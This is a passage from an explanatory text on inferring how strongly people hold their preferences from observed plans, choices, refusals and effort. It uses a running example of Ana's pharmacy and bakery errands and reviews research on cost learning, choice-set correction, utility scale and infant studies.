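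Sometimes no set of costs can make all the plans optimal. In one example, a plan for reaching B goes from A to C to B, and a plan for reaching C goes from A to B to C. If every action has a positive cost, the first plan can be optimal only if going from A to C costs less than going from A to B. The second can be optimal only if the reverse is true. Both conditions can't hold at once, so the method finds costs that make only one of the plans optimal.

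Morales and colleagues do not apply their method to soft goals, but Keyder and Geffner's rewriting suggests a way to do so. In the rewritten problem, the value of an errand is the cost of the action that skips it, so a method that learns action costs could in principle learn the weights. The method would need some changes, such as keeping the travel times fixed and allowing actions with zero cost.

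The result for Ana would still be a lower bound. When several sets of costs explain the plans equally well, Morales and colleagues choose the one with the smallest total. For her 22-minute trip, this rule would give two weights that add up to exactly 22, such as (7, 15) or (10, 12), although the trip is consistent with a wide range of weights, including (100, 100).

Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints*, learn a person's soft constraints. A simulated robot sets a table in a kitchen, and a simulated user compares pairs of recordings of its behaviour. A neural network uses these comparisons to predict whether the user wants the cupboards and other containers left open or closed, how the user feels about the robot operating many of them, and in what order the user wants the tasks done.

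A user's answer may fit several preferences, much as Ana's trip fits several pairs of weights. If the user prefers a recording in which the robot closes the cupboards and serves snacks before setting out dishes, the reason could be either feature or both. Narcomey and colleagues therefore train one version of the network to predict probabilities for the possible preferences.

Narcomey and colleagues do not learn how much each preference matters. Suppose a user wants the cupboards closed but also wants the robot to handle as few of them as possible. If the cupboards are open at the start, the robot cannot fully satisfy both preferences. Narcomey and colleagues note that the right choice depends on the costs attached to the two preferences, and they set those costs so that all preferences are equally important.

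*Learning Probabilistic Hierarchical Task Networks to Capture User Preferences* (2010) presents a method that learns, from example plans alone, how likely a user is to choose each way of carrying out a task. The method accounts for which alternatives were available, because otherwise someone who takes the bus whenever the trains are not running might seem to prefer buses. Converting these probabilities into strengths of preference requires a further assumption about how people choose.

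## What the frequency of past choices shows

One trip reveals little about Ana's weights, but an observer with a record of a hundred trips knows how often she pursued each goal. These frequencies can set the prior in Ramírez and Geffner's formula, although most recognisers give every candidate goal the same prior. *Inferring Agents Preferences as Priors for Probabilistic Goal Recognition* (Gusmão, Pereira and Meneguzzi, 2021) estimates the prior from past episodes and calls it the agent's "preferences".

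### Counting recognised goals

In their version of the problem, the recogniser receives many observation sequences instead of one. Before each episode, the agent draws its goal from a fixed probability distribution that the recogniser cannot see, and the task is to recover that distribution. The method has three steps:

1. Recognise the goal of each sequence separately and without a prior, so that the prior cannot bias the count. The recogniser scores each candidate by the share of its landmarks (here, facts that every plan for the goal must make true) that appear in the observations.
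2. Compare the answer with the true goal. If the true goal is among the top-ranked candidates, add one to the count of every top-ranked candidate. Otherwise, leave the counts unchanged.
3. Convert the counts into probabilities. For n candidates and a count C(G) for each goal G,

P(G) = (k + C(G)) / (kn + ΣC), where ΣC is the sum of all the counts.

Laplace smoothing adds k imaginary observations of each goal so that no goal gets a probability of zero. If Ana's counts are six for the pharmacy, two for the bakery and none for both, setting k to 1 gives estimates of 7/11, 3/11 and 1/11.

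The second step requires knowing the true goal of every past episode, and anyone who knew those goals could count them directly. The check also undercounts goals that are hard to recognise. If Ana goes to the two shops equally often but the recogniser misses half of her bakery trips, the pharmacy's count will be twice the bakery's.

Gusmão and colleagues tested the method with two hidden distributions. In one, the agent pursued the same goal every time. In the other, it pursued a favourite goal half the time and otherwise chose among the rest, more often picking goals similar to the favourite. Each problem had ten sequences per candidate goal. For accuracy, a tie for first place counts as correct, as it did for Q in the 2010 tests. The max-norm is the largest gap between a goal's true and estimated probabilities.

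| Domain and share of actions seen | Accuracy, equal priors | Accuracy, single goal | Accuracy, mixed goals | Max-norm, single goal | Max-norm, mixed goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block words, 10% | 21.9% | 67.9% | 43.9% | 0.610 | 0.315 |
| Block words, 100% | 100% | 100% | 65.6% | 0.257 | 0.165 |
| Logistics, 10% | 62.2% | 100% | 79.6% | 0.513 | 0.262 |
| Logistics, 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.082 | 0.060 |

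The learned priors helped most when the recogniser was given few actions. In block words, when it was given all the actions, the priors lowered accuracy for mixed goals from 100% to 65.6%. Without them, the recogniser returned 1.5 goals on average, and the priors probably broke those ties in favour of the agent's usual goal when the agent was pursuing another.

The estimates were often far off. In logistics, with a tenth of the actions observed, the estimated probability of a goal the agent always pursued was only about 49%. Gusmão and colleagues attribute the errors to the small number of samples. That explains the error in the last row, where smoothing alone turns 100 correct recognitions among 10 candidates into 101/110, or 0.082 short of certainty. But more samples would not remove errors that come from ties, because a candidate that always ties with the true goal gets the same count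 however long the record is.

### Frequent goals and important goals

Even a perfect estimate would only show how often the agent pursues each goal. Suppose Ana travels to work 220 times in one year and to a hospital emergency department once. With these two candidate goals and k = 1, the prior is 99.1% for work and 0.9% for the hospital. An observer who sees her leave the house should expect her to go to work. But an assistant that treated these probabilities as measures of importance would wrongly conclude that work matters to her about 110 times as much as emergency treatment.

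How often someone pursues a goal depends on both how often the occasion arises and what they choose when it does. On the 220 days Ana went to work, she had no reason to go to the hospital, so those trips are no evidence that she puts work first. If the emergency fell on a working day, she had reason to go to both places, and her choice of the hospital is better evidence of her priorities than the 220 trips to work. Gusmão and colleagues also allow that the frequency of a choice may not reflect preference, and they propose future work on agents that deliberately choose undesired goals to skew the estimated prior.

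Past behaviour can also improve recognition without measuring how important a goal is. *Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition* (Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues, 2023) describes someone who drinks two beers in front of the television and then walks to the toilet. No plan for using the toilet requires drinking beer, so two planning-based recognisers ignored the beers. They ranked the toilet first only at the fifth of the last six observations, when the person had reached it. After the researchers added a model of which facts tend to accompany which goals, with its numbers set by hand for this example, the toilet ranked first after one observation, although the model does not estimate how urgent the trip is.

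### Learning how someone carries out a task

Counting also applies to the ways a person carries out a task. In *Learning User Plan Preferences Obfuscated by Feasibility Constraints* and the longer *Learning Probabilistic Hierarchical Task Networks to Capture User Preferences*, Li, Cushing and colleagues (2009) represent a person's preferences as a task network in which each method has a probability. In their example, the task "travel" has two methods, the train (80%) and the bus (20%). A plan's probability is the product of the probabilities of the methods that produce it, and a more probable plan counts as more preferred. The traveller could also reach the destination by hitchhiking but loathes it, so no method in the network produces it.

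The learner receives only sequences of actions and has to construct the tasks. It first finds steps that often occur next to each other and replaces them with a new task. For instance, "get in, get out" becomes a single task called "ride". The plan of someone with a day pass is then "buy ticket, ride, ride, ride", and the learner adds a method that allows repeated rides. It continues until every plan reduces to one top-level task.

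In the second phase, the learner finds the most probable way to break down each plan, then sets each method's probability to its frequency in those breakdowns. It repeats both steps until the probabilities converge.

Li and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose preferences they wrote themselves. One user preferred to move packages by plane rather than truck, with few changes of vehicle. After 100 plans, the learner assigned a probability of 58% to a flight, 25% to a truck and 17% to splitting the move into two. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the learned and true distributions, which is zero when they match, was 0.04. It was 0.52 for a user with a strategy for mining gold, which involved more repetition.

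### Correcting for what was possible

The frequency of past choices can reflect what was possible instead of what the person prefers. A traveller may take the bus only because no trains are running. Similarly, someone who has to work from Monday to Friday and does as they like at weekends has five working days for every two free ones, so a system that learns preferences from these frequencies is biased towards work by a factor of 5/2.

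To correct for this, Li and colleagues assume that the observer knows the set F of plans that were possible on each occasion, which a planner could generate. Let p(φ) be the probability that the person would choose plan φ if every plan were possible. When only the plans in F are possible, the probability becomes

P(φ | F) = p(φ) / Σ p(φ′), summing over the plans φ′ in F.

On a day when work is the only possibility, this probability is 1 whatever the value of p(work), so the day carries no information about preference. When F contains two plans φ and φ′, both probabilities have the same denominator, and the odds between them are

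P(φ | F) / P(φ′ | F) = p(φ) / p(φ′).

The odds of choosing φ over φ′ don't depend on the other plans in F. If a second set contains φ′ and a third plan φ″, we can multiply these odds by the odds of choosing φ′ over φ″ to compare φ with φ″, even if the person never had to choose between them.

In Li and colleagues' example, a traveller who can go by plane or train takes the plane three times and the train once. When the options are train and bike, the same traveller takes the train five times and the bike once. The odds of the traveller choosing the plane over the bike are therefore 3 × 5 = 15 to 1.

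| Way of travelling | Times chosen | Share of trips | Corrected weight | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 3 | 30% | 15 | 71% |
| Train | 6 | 60% | 5 | 24% |
| Bike | 1 | 10% | 1 | 5% |

The train leads the raw count because it was available on all ten trips, but the plane leads after the correction. With so few trips, the corrected numbers are sensitive to each choice. One more train journey when the plane was available would halve the odds of plane over bike, to 7.5 to 1. If two sets share several plans, each shared plan gives a separate estimate of how to scale one set to the other, and the method averages them.

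Young children also take the available options into account. *The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) models an experiment in which three- and four-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet take five red discs from a box of toys, then picked the toy they thought the puppet liked. Each child did this twice, with different objects. On average, children picked the type of toy the puppet had taken 0.96 times out of 2 when the box held only that type, 1.29 times when that type made up half the box, and 1.67 times when it made up 18%. The puppet made the same five choices each time, but they were better evidence of a preference when the toy was rare.

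Li and colleagues tested the correction by comparing it with the uncorrected learner on simulated users whose less preferred plans were more often possible. Each learner had to choose which of two plans the user preferred. It gained a point for a right answer, lost one for a wrong answer, and scored nothing for no answer, so guessing would average zero. With plenty of data on randomly generated users, the corrected learner came close to a perfect score and the uncorrected one did slightly worse than guessing. For the package user, the corrected learner scored 0.847 and the uncorrected one 0.342. For the gold miner, they scored 0.706 and 0.605. Counting each missing answer as wrong made no significant difference. Li and colleagues did not test the method on real people.

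### Where the correction breaks down

Two options can be compared through a chain of odds only if past choices link them. If a traveller has chosen only between car and hitchhiking on some occasions, and only between plane and train on others, no choice links the two pairs. Li and colleagues' learner then returns "unknown" for whether the traveller prefers the car to the plane.

Even overlapping sets are not always enough to estimate such weights uniquely. *On Sinkhorn's Algorithm and Choice Modeling* (2023) gives the general condition. If we draw an arrow from one option to another whenever the person chose the second while the first was available, it must be possible to get from any option to any other by following arrows. If our traveller had taken the plane all four times, no arrow would lead from the plane to the train, and the data would set no upper limit on the odds of choosing the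 plane over the train. Li and colleagues give a tiny weight to plans the person never chose, so in such cases the odds depend on how tiny that weight is. Ana's single trip to the hospital has the same problem, since she has never chosen work over emergency treatment.

The correction also assumes that the odds between two plans stay the same whatever other plans are possible, which economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, note that people commonly violate this assumption, for example by choosing a medium-priced bottle of wine because it is placed between a cheaper one and a more expensive one.

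Li and colleagues also assume that desires do not depend on what is possible, or the reverse. They mention an exception, the fox in Aesop's fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. In their tests, they made unpopular plans possible more often, but this caused no problems because each simulated user's preferences were fixed. Problems arise when preferences vary and the options vary with them.

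Tomlinson and colleagues illustrate this with a population that is one quarter cat people and three quarters dog people. Cat people choose a dog a quarter of the time and dog people three quarters of the time, and offering fish as well changes neither figure. But cat people usually see only cats and dogs, while dog people usually see fish too. As a result, people choose dogs 50% of the time without fish and 70% of the time with fish, so fish seem to make dogs more attractive. If both groups saw the same options, people would choose dogs 62.5% of the time with or without fish.

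A single person's record can mislead in the same way. If the traveller considers flying only when in a hurry and cycling only when there is plenty of time, the first odds apply to hurried days and the second to leisurely ones. Their product, 15 to 1, may not apply to any day. Recommendations create a similar problem. Tomlinson and colleagues found that an uncorrected model of hotel bookings overstated the importance of price, because many users saw hotels that already suited them and picked the cheapest.

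The observer can also be wrong about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger pack will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. In the paper's simulations, such mistakes often made no difference to what the robot did, but in the worst cases the robot believed the opposite of the truth.

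### From odds to differences in utility

To turn the corrected weights into strengths of preference, suppose the person follows a Boltzmann rule and chooses option i with probability proportional to e^(βu_i), where u_i is its utility and β again sets how strictly the person keeps to the better option. The odds of i to j are then e^(β(u_i − u_j)), so

u_i − u_j = ln(odds) / β.

For the traveller, ln 3 is about 1.10, ln 5 is about 1.61 and ln 15 is about 2.71. If we measure utility in euros, these values of β give the following differences:

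| β, per euro | Plane over train | Train over bike | Plane over bike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1.10 | €1.61 | €2.71 |
| 0.1 | €11 | €16 | €27 |
| 0.01 | €110 | €161 | €271 |

The traveller's ten choices fit all three rows equally well. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) proves the general result that multiplying every utility by a positive number and dividing β by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. A careful traveller with mild preferences therefore behaves exactly like a careless one with strong preferences. More trips would give a better estimate of the odds but would not help to choose a row. Yet an assistant deciding whether to spend an extra €50 on a flight should book the plane if the last row is right and the train if either of the other two is.

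Under this rule, all the information about how strongly a person prefers an option comes from the times they do not choose their favourite. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) describes the two extremes of noise. Without noise, the person always chooses the better option, however small the difference, so the record shows only a ranking. As the noise grows without limit, the choice between two options approaches a coin toss.

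Researchers usually fix the scale by convention, for example by setting the noise to 1 or by giving the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) estimates utility and noise together, but acknowledges that the choices cannot separate them. A convention still lets us compare differences in utility within one person. In every row, the traveller's preference for the train over the bike is about one and a half times as strong as their preference for the plane over the train. This comparison fails if β differs between the two kinds of occasion, for example because the traveller books flights carefully but decides between train and bike when tired.

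*Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) also allows for a bias toward each option that is separate from its utility. The logarithm of the odds is then β(u_i − u_j) plus the difference between the two biases. If the traveller tends to book flights out of habit, the bias could produce odds of 3 to 1 even if both options had the same utility. To express differences in utility in euros, an observer would need choices in which something of known worth varies, such as the fare or the effort the journey takes.

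### Learning costs from plan logs

Morales and colleagues learn action costs from logs of plans. Their method avoids choice noise by checking only whether each plan is optimal. The scale of the costs is still a convention, because multiplying every cost by ten leaves the same plans optimal. They set the scale by requiring every action to cost at least 1 and then preferring the smallest total.

This approach can also discard information about how often each option was chosen. Suppose a driver takes the motorway three times and a back road once for the same journey. If the two routes have equal costs and no other route has a lower cost, all four plans are optimal, which is the best possible result by the method's main criterion. The driver would appear indifferent between the routes, even after 99 trips by motorway and one by the back road.

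On a grid navigation task, the best version made 81% of the plans optimal when it had 10 plans to explain, compared with 27% when every action had a cost of 1. With 1,000 plans, both figures were 37%. Many of the plans conflicted because they came from a planner that generated 100 different ones for each task, rather than from a person with consistent preferences.

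## What effort, refusals and chosen routes show about strength of preference

Ana's walking time gives an observer a known quantity to measure her preference against, which the frequency of her choices does not. If she walks 10 minutes for her medicine, the observer can express its value to her in minutes without guessing how carefully she chooses. People seem to infer each other's preferences from effort in this way all the time, and psychologists have a theory of how they do it.

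In *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016) propose that people assume others choose whatever brings the most reward for the least cost. The theory describes how people interpret actions, not how they decide. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues accept that utility theory often fails to predict economic behaviour, but they think the intuitive version can still be useful, much as intuitive physics helps us catch a ball.

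### Reward minus cost

The basic formula gives the utility of taking action A to reach a state S:

U(A, S) = R(S) − C(A),

where R is the reward of the state and C is the cost of the action. This has the same form as the net benefit of a plan. In the full model, the observer works in two directions:

1. To predict what someone will do, the observer starts from the person's rewards and costs, works out the utility of each plan, and converts the utilities into probabilities with the Boltzmann rule.
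2. To explain what someone did, the observer applies Bayes' rule: P(C, R | actions) ∝ P(actions | C, R) P(C, R).

Here the person can also do nothing, and will do nothing if every plan takes more effort than the reward is worth. The reward therefore stays in the calculation instead of cancelling out as it does in the standard goal recogniser.

Suppose a friend would like a coffee, and we know how long the walk to the café takes:

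| | 2-minute walk | 60-minute walk |
|---|---|---|
| The friend goes | The coffee is worth at least 2 minutes | The coffee is worth at least 60 minutes |
| The friend stays | The coffee is worth at most 2 minutes | The coffee is worth at most 60 minutes |

If the friend accepts a walk for coffee, its length is a lower bound on how far they would walk for it, and if they refuse, it is an upper bound. We learn most when they accept a long walk or refuse a short one. We learn little when they accept a 2-minute walk or refuse an hour-long one, because almost anyone who likes coffee would do the same.

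If the rewards are known, an observer can infer in the same way how much effort an action takes. Someone who passes up a large reward would probably have needed a lot of effort to get it, while someone who passes up a small one might have needed almost any amount.

Goal recognisers normally receive no data on refusals. To use a refusal as evidence, an observer has to know that the person had the opportunity and what they would have had to give up to take it.

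### Experiments with children, infants and adults

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which five-year-olds watched a puppet choose between crackers and cookies. The puppet took the crackers when both were equally far away, but took the cookies when they were closer. The children tended to say that it preferred crackers, even though it had chosen each snack once.

The two choices are consistent. The first shows that the puppet values crackers at least as much as cookies. The second shows that the difference in value is no greater than the extra effort of reaching the crackers. If that effort equals a 3-minute walk, the puppet's preference for crackers is worth between 0 and 3 minutes of walking.

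In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) looked for the same ability in much younger children. They showed 80 infants animations of a character that could approach either of two other characters. For one, it jumped over a low barrier but turned back at a medium one. For the other, it jumped over the medium barrier but turned back at a high one. It made the same pleased sound before every jump and the same neutral sound before every refusal.

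In the test, the character stood between the two targets on level ground and approached one of them. Infants tend to look longer at events they did not expect. If they had worked out which target the character valued more, they should look longer when it chose the other one.

A higher barrier also requires a longer and faster jump, so infants might have responded to distance or speed instead of effort. Liu and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with ramps of different steepness. In both of these experiments the character climbed higher for the preferred target, so they ran a third with gaps of different widths in level ground. These are the average looking times:

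| Obstacle | Infants | Character chooses the lower-value target | Character chooses the higher-value target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | 24 | 28.4 seconds | 21.8 seconds |
| Ramps | 24 | 30.9 seconds | 27.1 seconds |
| Gaps | 32 | 23.1 seconds | 17.5 seconds |
| All three | 80 | 27.0 seconds | 21.6 seconds |

The difference was statistically significant in each experiment, with p-values between 0.015 and 0.019. The tests for ramps and gaps were one-tailed because by then the researchers had predicted its direction. They also compared computational models of the infants' expectations, and only a model with abstract variables for both cost and reward accounted for all these results and those of several earlier studies.

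The character reached the two targets equally often and refused them equally often, so a method that only counted its choices would have found no preference. If the low, medium and high obstacles take 1, 2 and 3 units of effort, the first target is worth between 1 and 2 units to the character, and the second between 2 and 3. The second must be worth at least as much as the first, because the character got past the medium obstacle for the second but refused to do so for the first.

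The difference in value could be almost nothing, if both targets are worth about 2, or as much as 2, if they are worth 1 and 3. Liu and colleagues claim only that infants form "ordinal representations of reward", meaning that infants can tell which target the character values more. Their test could show only the order, because the two targets were equally hard to reach, and the character would choose the one it valued more whether the difference was large or small.

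The risk an agent accepts can also indicate how strongly it prefers a goal. In *Dangerous Ground*, Liu, Pepe and colleagues (2022) kept a character's jumps to two targets identical in distance and time but varied the depth of the trench below. A deeper trench meant a worse fall if the character slipped, which it never did. The 32 thirteen-month-olds in the first experiment looked longer when the character chose the target for which it had taken the smaller risk (24.6 seconds, against 21.5 when it chose the other). Ten-month-olds did not succeed consistently on such tasks.

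Other results suggest that the ability is limited at ten months. In *Do Infants Think That Agents Choose What's Best?* (2020), Schlingloff, Tatone and colleagues showed 24 infants a character that always picked one kind of fruit over another, for example a banana over a strawberry. The character then chose between one banana and three. If the infants expected it to prefer three, they should have looked longer when it went for one, but on average they looked longer when it went for three (19.3 seconds against 15.0).

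In a second experiment, one of two identical bananas lay behind a high wall and the other behind a low one. The infants did not look significantly longer when the character took the harder route, and Schlingloff and colleagues reached the same conclusion after repeating the experiment without sound effects. Infants may therefore have a narrower skill than the full theory implies, but the bounds follow from the formula regardless of what infants can infer.

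Researchers have tested finer judgements with adults. In an example from Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, a character crosses a map with two kinds of terrain to reach a destination, and can pick up an orange package, a white package or neither on the way. From its path, the model infers that the blue terrain is easier to cross than the pink and that the white package is worth more to the character than the orange one. The adults saw many such maps, with different paths and layouts, and judged how hard each terrain was to cross and how much the character valued each package.

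A separate paper with almost the same title, *The naïve utility calculus*, compares the full model with simpler ones that infer only the character's goal. The full model fitted people's judgements better. The simpler models could infer that the character was going for the white package, but not how much effort the package was worth. However, the comparison measures agreement with human observers, who can be wrong about what someone wants.

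### Ana's second day

On the first day, Ana did both errands in 22 minutes, which showed that u_B is at least 12, u_P is at least 7, and their sum is at least 22. A few days later she needs medicine and bread again, but roadworks have closed the usual street between the shops, so the walk between them now takes 30 minutes. Ana knows this before she leaves, and she goes only to the pharmacy.

Suppose again that she chooses like a net-benefit planner and that the errands are worth as much to her as before. Her trip has a net benefit of u_P − 10, and we can compare it with the alternatives:

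| Alternative | Net benefit | What her choice implies |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | u_P is at least 10 |
| Bakery only | u_B − 15 | u_P is at least u_B − 5 |
| Pharmacy, then bakery | u_P + u_B − 40 | u_B is at most 30 |
| Bakery, then pharmacy | u_P + u_B − 45 | u_B is at most 35 |

Together, the two days show that u_B lies between 12 and 30, and that u_P is at least 10 or u_B − 5, whichever is larger. (We are still assuming that Ana can't walk back past her house. If she could, the bakery would be only 25 minutes from the pharmacy, and the upper bound on u_B would fall to 25.)

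After the first day, an observer could not tell whether she valued the pharmacy at 8 and the other errand at 100, or the pharmacy at 100 and the other errand at 14. These two possibilities lead to opposite decisions if she has time for only one errand. The second day rules out the first possibility. If she can do only one errand and the direct walks take as long as before, she should go to the pharmacy, because she chose it when both single trips were available.

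She may still value the bakery errand more. If she valued the pharmacy errand at 10 and the bakery errand at 14, she would make exactly the trips we saw, choosing the pharmacy only because it is closer. With those values, she would no longer leave the house for the medicine alone if the pharmacy moved next door to the bakery, 15 minutes from her home.

We also have no upper bound on u_P, because Ana has never turned down a trip to the pharmacy. If she stayed home on a day when the pharmacy was 45 minutes away and the bakery was closed, we would know that u_P was at most 45.

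We can soften these bounds to allow for imperfect choices. The next table applies the Boltzmann rule to all five trips, with β = 0.1:

| Values (u_P, u_B) | Probability of both errands, pharmacy first, on day one | Probability of pharmacy only on day two | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 100) | 0.40 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| (30, 20) | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| (100, 14) | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| (1,000, 14) | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.31 |

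The first day hardly changes the odds between any of these pairs. The second day multiplies the odds of (100, 14) over (8, 100) by almost 6,000, but the observer can't tell from it whether the medicine is worth 100 minutes or 1,000.

A single refusal was informative here because the road had changed. If Ana had made the same 22-minute trip a hundred times, we would be more certain of the lower bounds but still have no upper bound on either errand.

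### When an acceptance or refusal misleads

The bounds depend on why Ana skipped the bakery. If she had a fixed budget of 35 minutes, she could not have done both errands on the second day, however much she wanted the bread, so her refusal would put no upper limit on u_B. But either errand alone would have fitted the budget, so we could infer from her choice that the pharmacy errand is worth at least as much to her as the bakery errand. The net-benefit model does not allow that inference, and we cannot tell from the trip alone which model is right.

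Ana's beliefs also matter because, as Jara-Ettinger and colleagues point out, people act on the effort and rewards they expect. If she thought the detour would take an hour, her refusal shows only that the bakery errand is worth at most 60 minutes. If she discovered the roadworks only when she came out of the pharmacy, she never compared the pharmacy with the bakery that day, so the second row of the table above no longer applies, though the upper bound of 30 still holds.

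Inexperienced people are more likely to choose something they will not want again. In another of the experiments, two puppets each chose one unfamiliar fruit over another, and then one of them said "yuck". Four-year-olds correctly picked that puppet as the one that had never seen the fruits. Ana's first visit to a new pharmacy is likewise weaker evidence of where she will go next than her tenth visit is.

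How hard or unpleasant an action is also differs from person to person. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues showed two-year-olds two puppets, one that could make a toy play music on the first attempt and one that needed several. Both puppets then refused to help a parent with the toy. The children judged the less competent puppet to be nicer, presumably because helping would have been harder for it. An observer who did not know that the puppets differed in competence would have judged the two refusals alike. If Ana has hurt her knee and each minute of walking is twice as unpleasant as usual, her refusal to walk 30 minutes for bread shows only that the bread is worth less to her than avoiding 60 minutes of ordinary walking.

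The opposite problem arises when people enjoy the action itself. A man who cycles for an hour to a café may care very little about the coffee. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues assume that observers start by treating actions as undesirable in themselves and outcomes as rewarding, and consider other explanations when this one fails. This default is sensible, but it is part of the prior. A single ride to the café could be explained by excellent coffee or by a pleasant ride. If he also rides for an hour on days when the café is closed, it becomes more likely that he enjoys the ride.

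### Learning the costs of actions from routes

The same reasoning applies to the choice of route. Suppose Ana can reach the pharmacy in 10 minutes by crossing a busy road, or in 13 minutes through a park. If she goes through the park, avoiding the road is worth at least 3 minutes to her, assuming she has no other reason to go that way. If she crosses the road on a day when the park route takes 18 minutes, avoiding the road is worth at most 8 minutes to her.

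With many places and many routes, an observer needs a systematic way to find costs that fit. Morales and colleagues, whose method learns action costs from complete plans with known goals, do it in four steps:

1. For each observed plan, a planner generates up to k other plans that reach the same goal.
2. An optimisation program assigns a whole-number cost of at least 1 to each action. It chooses the costs that make as many observed plans as possible no more expensive than any of their alternatives.
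3. The program runs again. It keeps the number of optimal plans fixed and looks for the lowest total cost.
4. Actions that do not affect whether any observed plan is optimal get a cost of 1.

The method is guaranteed to find the best solution only if it considers every alternative plan, and larger problems have too many to generate.

Some plans conflict, as in the earlier trips, where one traveller goes to B through C and another goes to C through B. Morales and colleagues prove that the same conflict arises whenever each of two plans contains a complete alternative to the other plus at least one more action.

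A single plan can also be impossible to explain by the known goal alone. In one of their examples, the goal is to put block A on block B, but the agent first lifts an unrelated block, D, off another one and puts it on the table. Because every action has a positive cost, leaving out these two steps always gives a plan with a lower total cost. But the agent may have wanted D on the table as well. If we add that as a soft goal with a high enough value, the whole plan can be optimal. Similarly, the two travellers' behaviour makes sense if each wanted to visit both places. Behaviour that looks inefficient for the known goal may therefore be evidence of a goal the observer has left out.

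As the number of plans grows, such conflicts become more common. In a domain where an agent mixes cocktails, the shares of observed plans that the method made optimal when it considered 100 alternatives to each plan were:

| Observed plans | Learned costs | Every action costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 17% |
| 100 | 65% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 6% |

The method did much worse in a domain where vehicles deliver packages. With 10 plans, the costs it learned made 16% of them optimal, compared with 10% when every action cost 1. With 100 plans, the learned costs made none optimal, compared with 2%. These figures measure how well the costs explain the plans the method learned from, and even a good fit would not guarantee that the costs match anyone's preferences.

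This is because many sets of costs can explain the same plans. Divide Ana's route through the park into two legs with costs c₁ and c₂, and let c₃ be the cost of the busy road. Her choice of the park requires only that

c₁ + c₂ ≤ c₃.

The method picks the smallest whole numbers that satisfy the condition, which are 1, 1 and 2. But 1, 1 and 50 also satisfy it. With the first set Ana is indifferent between the routes, and with the second she would go far out of her way to avoid the road.

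Morales and colleagues also define a strict version, in which an observed plan must cost less than every alternative, not just the same or less. This would raise the cost of the busy road from 2 to 3. They illustrate the difference with a map of six places and two observed trips. If every road costs 1, both trips are optimal. If two of the other roads cost 2, both trips are still optimal, and no other route is as good. We cannot tell from the observed trips alone which version is right.

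A third version of the method starts from existing costs and changes them as little as possible. For Ana, these could be walking times of 6 and 7 minutes for the two legs through the park and 10 minutes for the busy road. The park route is optimal only if the 3-minute gap between the routes disappears. The method could raise the cost of the road to 13 or lower the cost of the second park leg to 4. Both are changes of 3, so choosing the smallest change doesn't settle which one to make.

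Ana dislikes the road in the first solution and enjoys the park in the second. If another errand takes her across the same road with no park nearby, the first predicts that she will accept a detour of up to three minutes to avoid it, and the second predicts that she will cross. Watching her on that errand would help decide between the two.

### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

Some changes to a person's rewards and costs do not affect any choice on a given map, so even unlimited observation there cannot detect them. One is the change of scale discussed with choice noise. Another is adding the same amount to the utility of every option, including doing nothing.

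A less obvious one shifts value between the steps of a plan and its end. Pick any number Φ for each place. Whenever the person goes from place x to place y, add Φ(y) − Φ(x) to the cost of that leg. Over a whole trip, the additions for the places in between cancel, which leaves

Φ(last place) − Φ(first place).

If we then add the same amount to the reward for ending the trip there, every trip has the same utility as before. Researchers who infer reward functions from behaviour call this kind of change potential shaping.

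To see what this means for Ana, go back to the original map and set Φ to 5 for the pharmacy and 0 for her home and the bakery:

| Leg or ending | Original | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of home to pharmacy | 10 | 15 |
| Cost of pharmacy to bakery | 12 | 7 |
| Cost of home to bakery | 15 | 15 |
| Cost of bakery to pharmacy | 12 | 17 |
| Extra reward for ending at the pharmacy | 0 | 5 |

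Going only to the pharmacy now costs 5 more, but ending there brings 5 more benefit. The trip to both shops with the pharmacy first still costs 15 + 7 = 22. All five trips keep their original net benefit, so Ana would choose each one with the same probability as before.

If time is the only drawback of walking, the observer can rule out the second column by timing the walk. But timing does not measure drawbacks such as danger, boredom or embarrassment, and if these are unknown, both columns are possible.

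The two versions stop being equivalent when Ana gets a new option. Suppose a taxi could take her from home to the pharmacy for a fare she considers as bad as 12 minutes of walking. In the original version she rates the walk at 10, so she would walk. In the changed version she rates it at 15, so she would take the taxi. An assistant that had learned the wrong version could predict all her old trips correctly and still book a taxi she did not want. Her response to the first offer of a taxi would distinguish the two versions, as the roadworks distinguished (8, 100) from (100, 14).

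### What hesitation adds

Two people can make the same choice at very different speeds. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to waver between options with similar utilities. If so, an observer could use hesitation as evidence of how close the utilities are.

On the second day, Ana refused a 30-minute walk to the bakery, and we know the errand is worth between 12 and 30 minutes to her. If she decided at once, its value is probably well below 30 minutes. If she stood outside the pharmacy for a while and checked the map twice, it may be closer to 30. She refuses in both cases, so we couldn't tell them apart from a record without times.

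To estimate a difference in utility, in minutes, from the length of a pause, the observer needs a decision where that difference is known. Suppose Ana takes about as long to refuse the walk to the bakery as she usually takes to choose between two routes that are identical except that one is 5 minutes longer. The difference in utility may then also be about 5 minutes, which would put u_B at about 25. This assumes that the same difference in utility produces the same delay in both kinds of decision.

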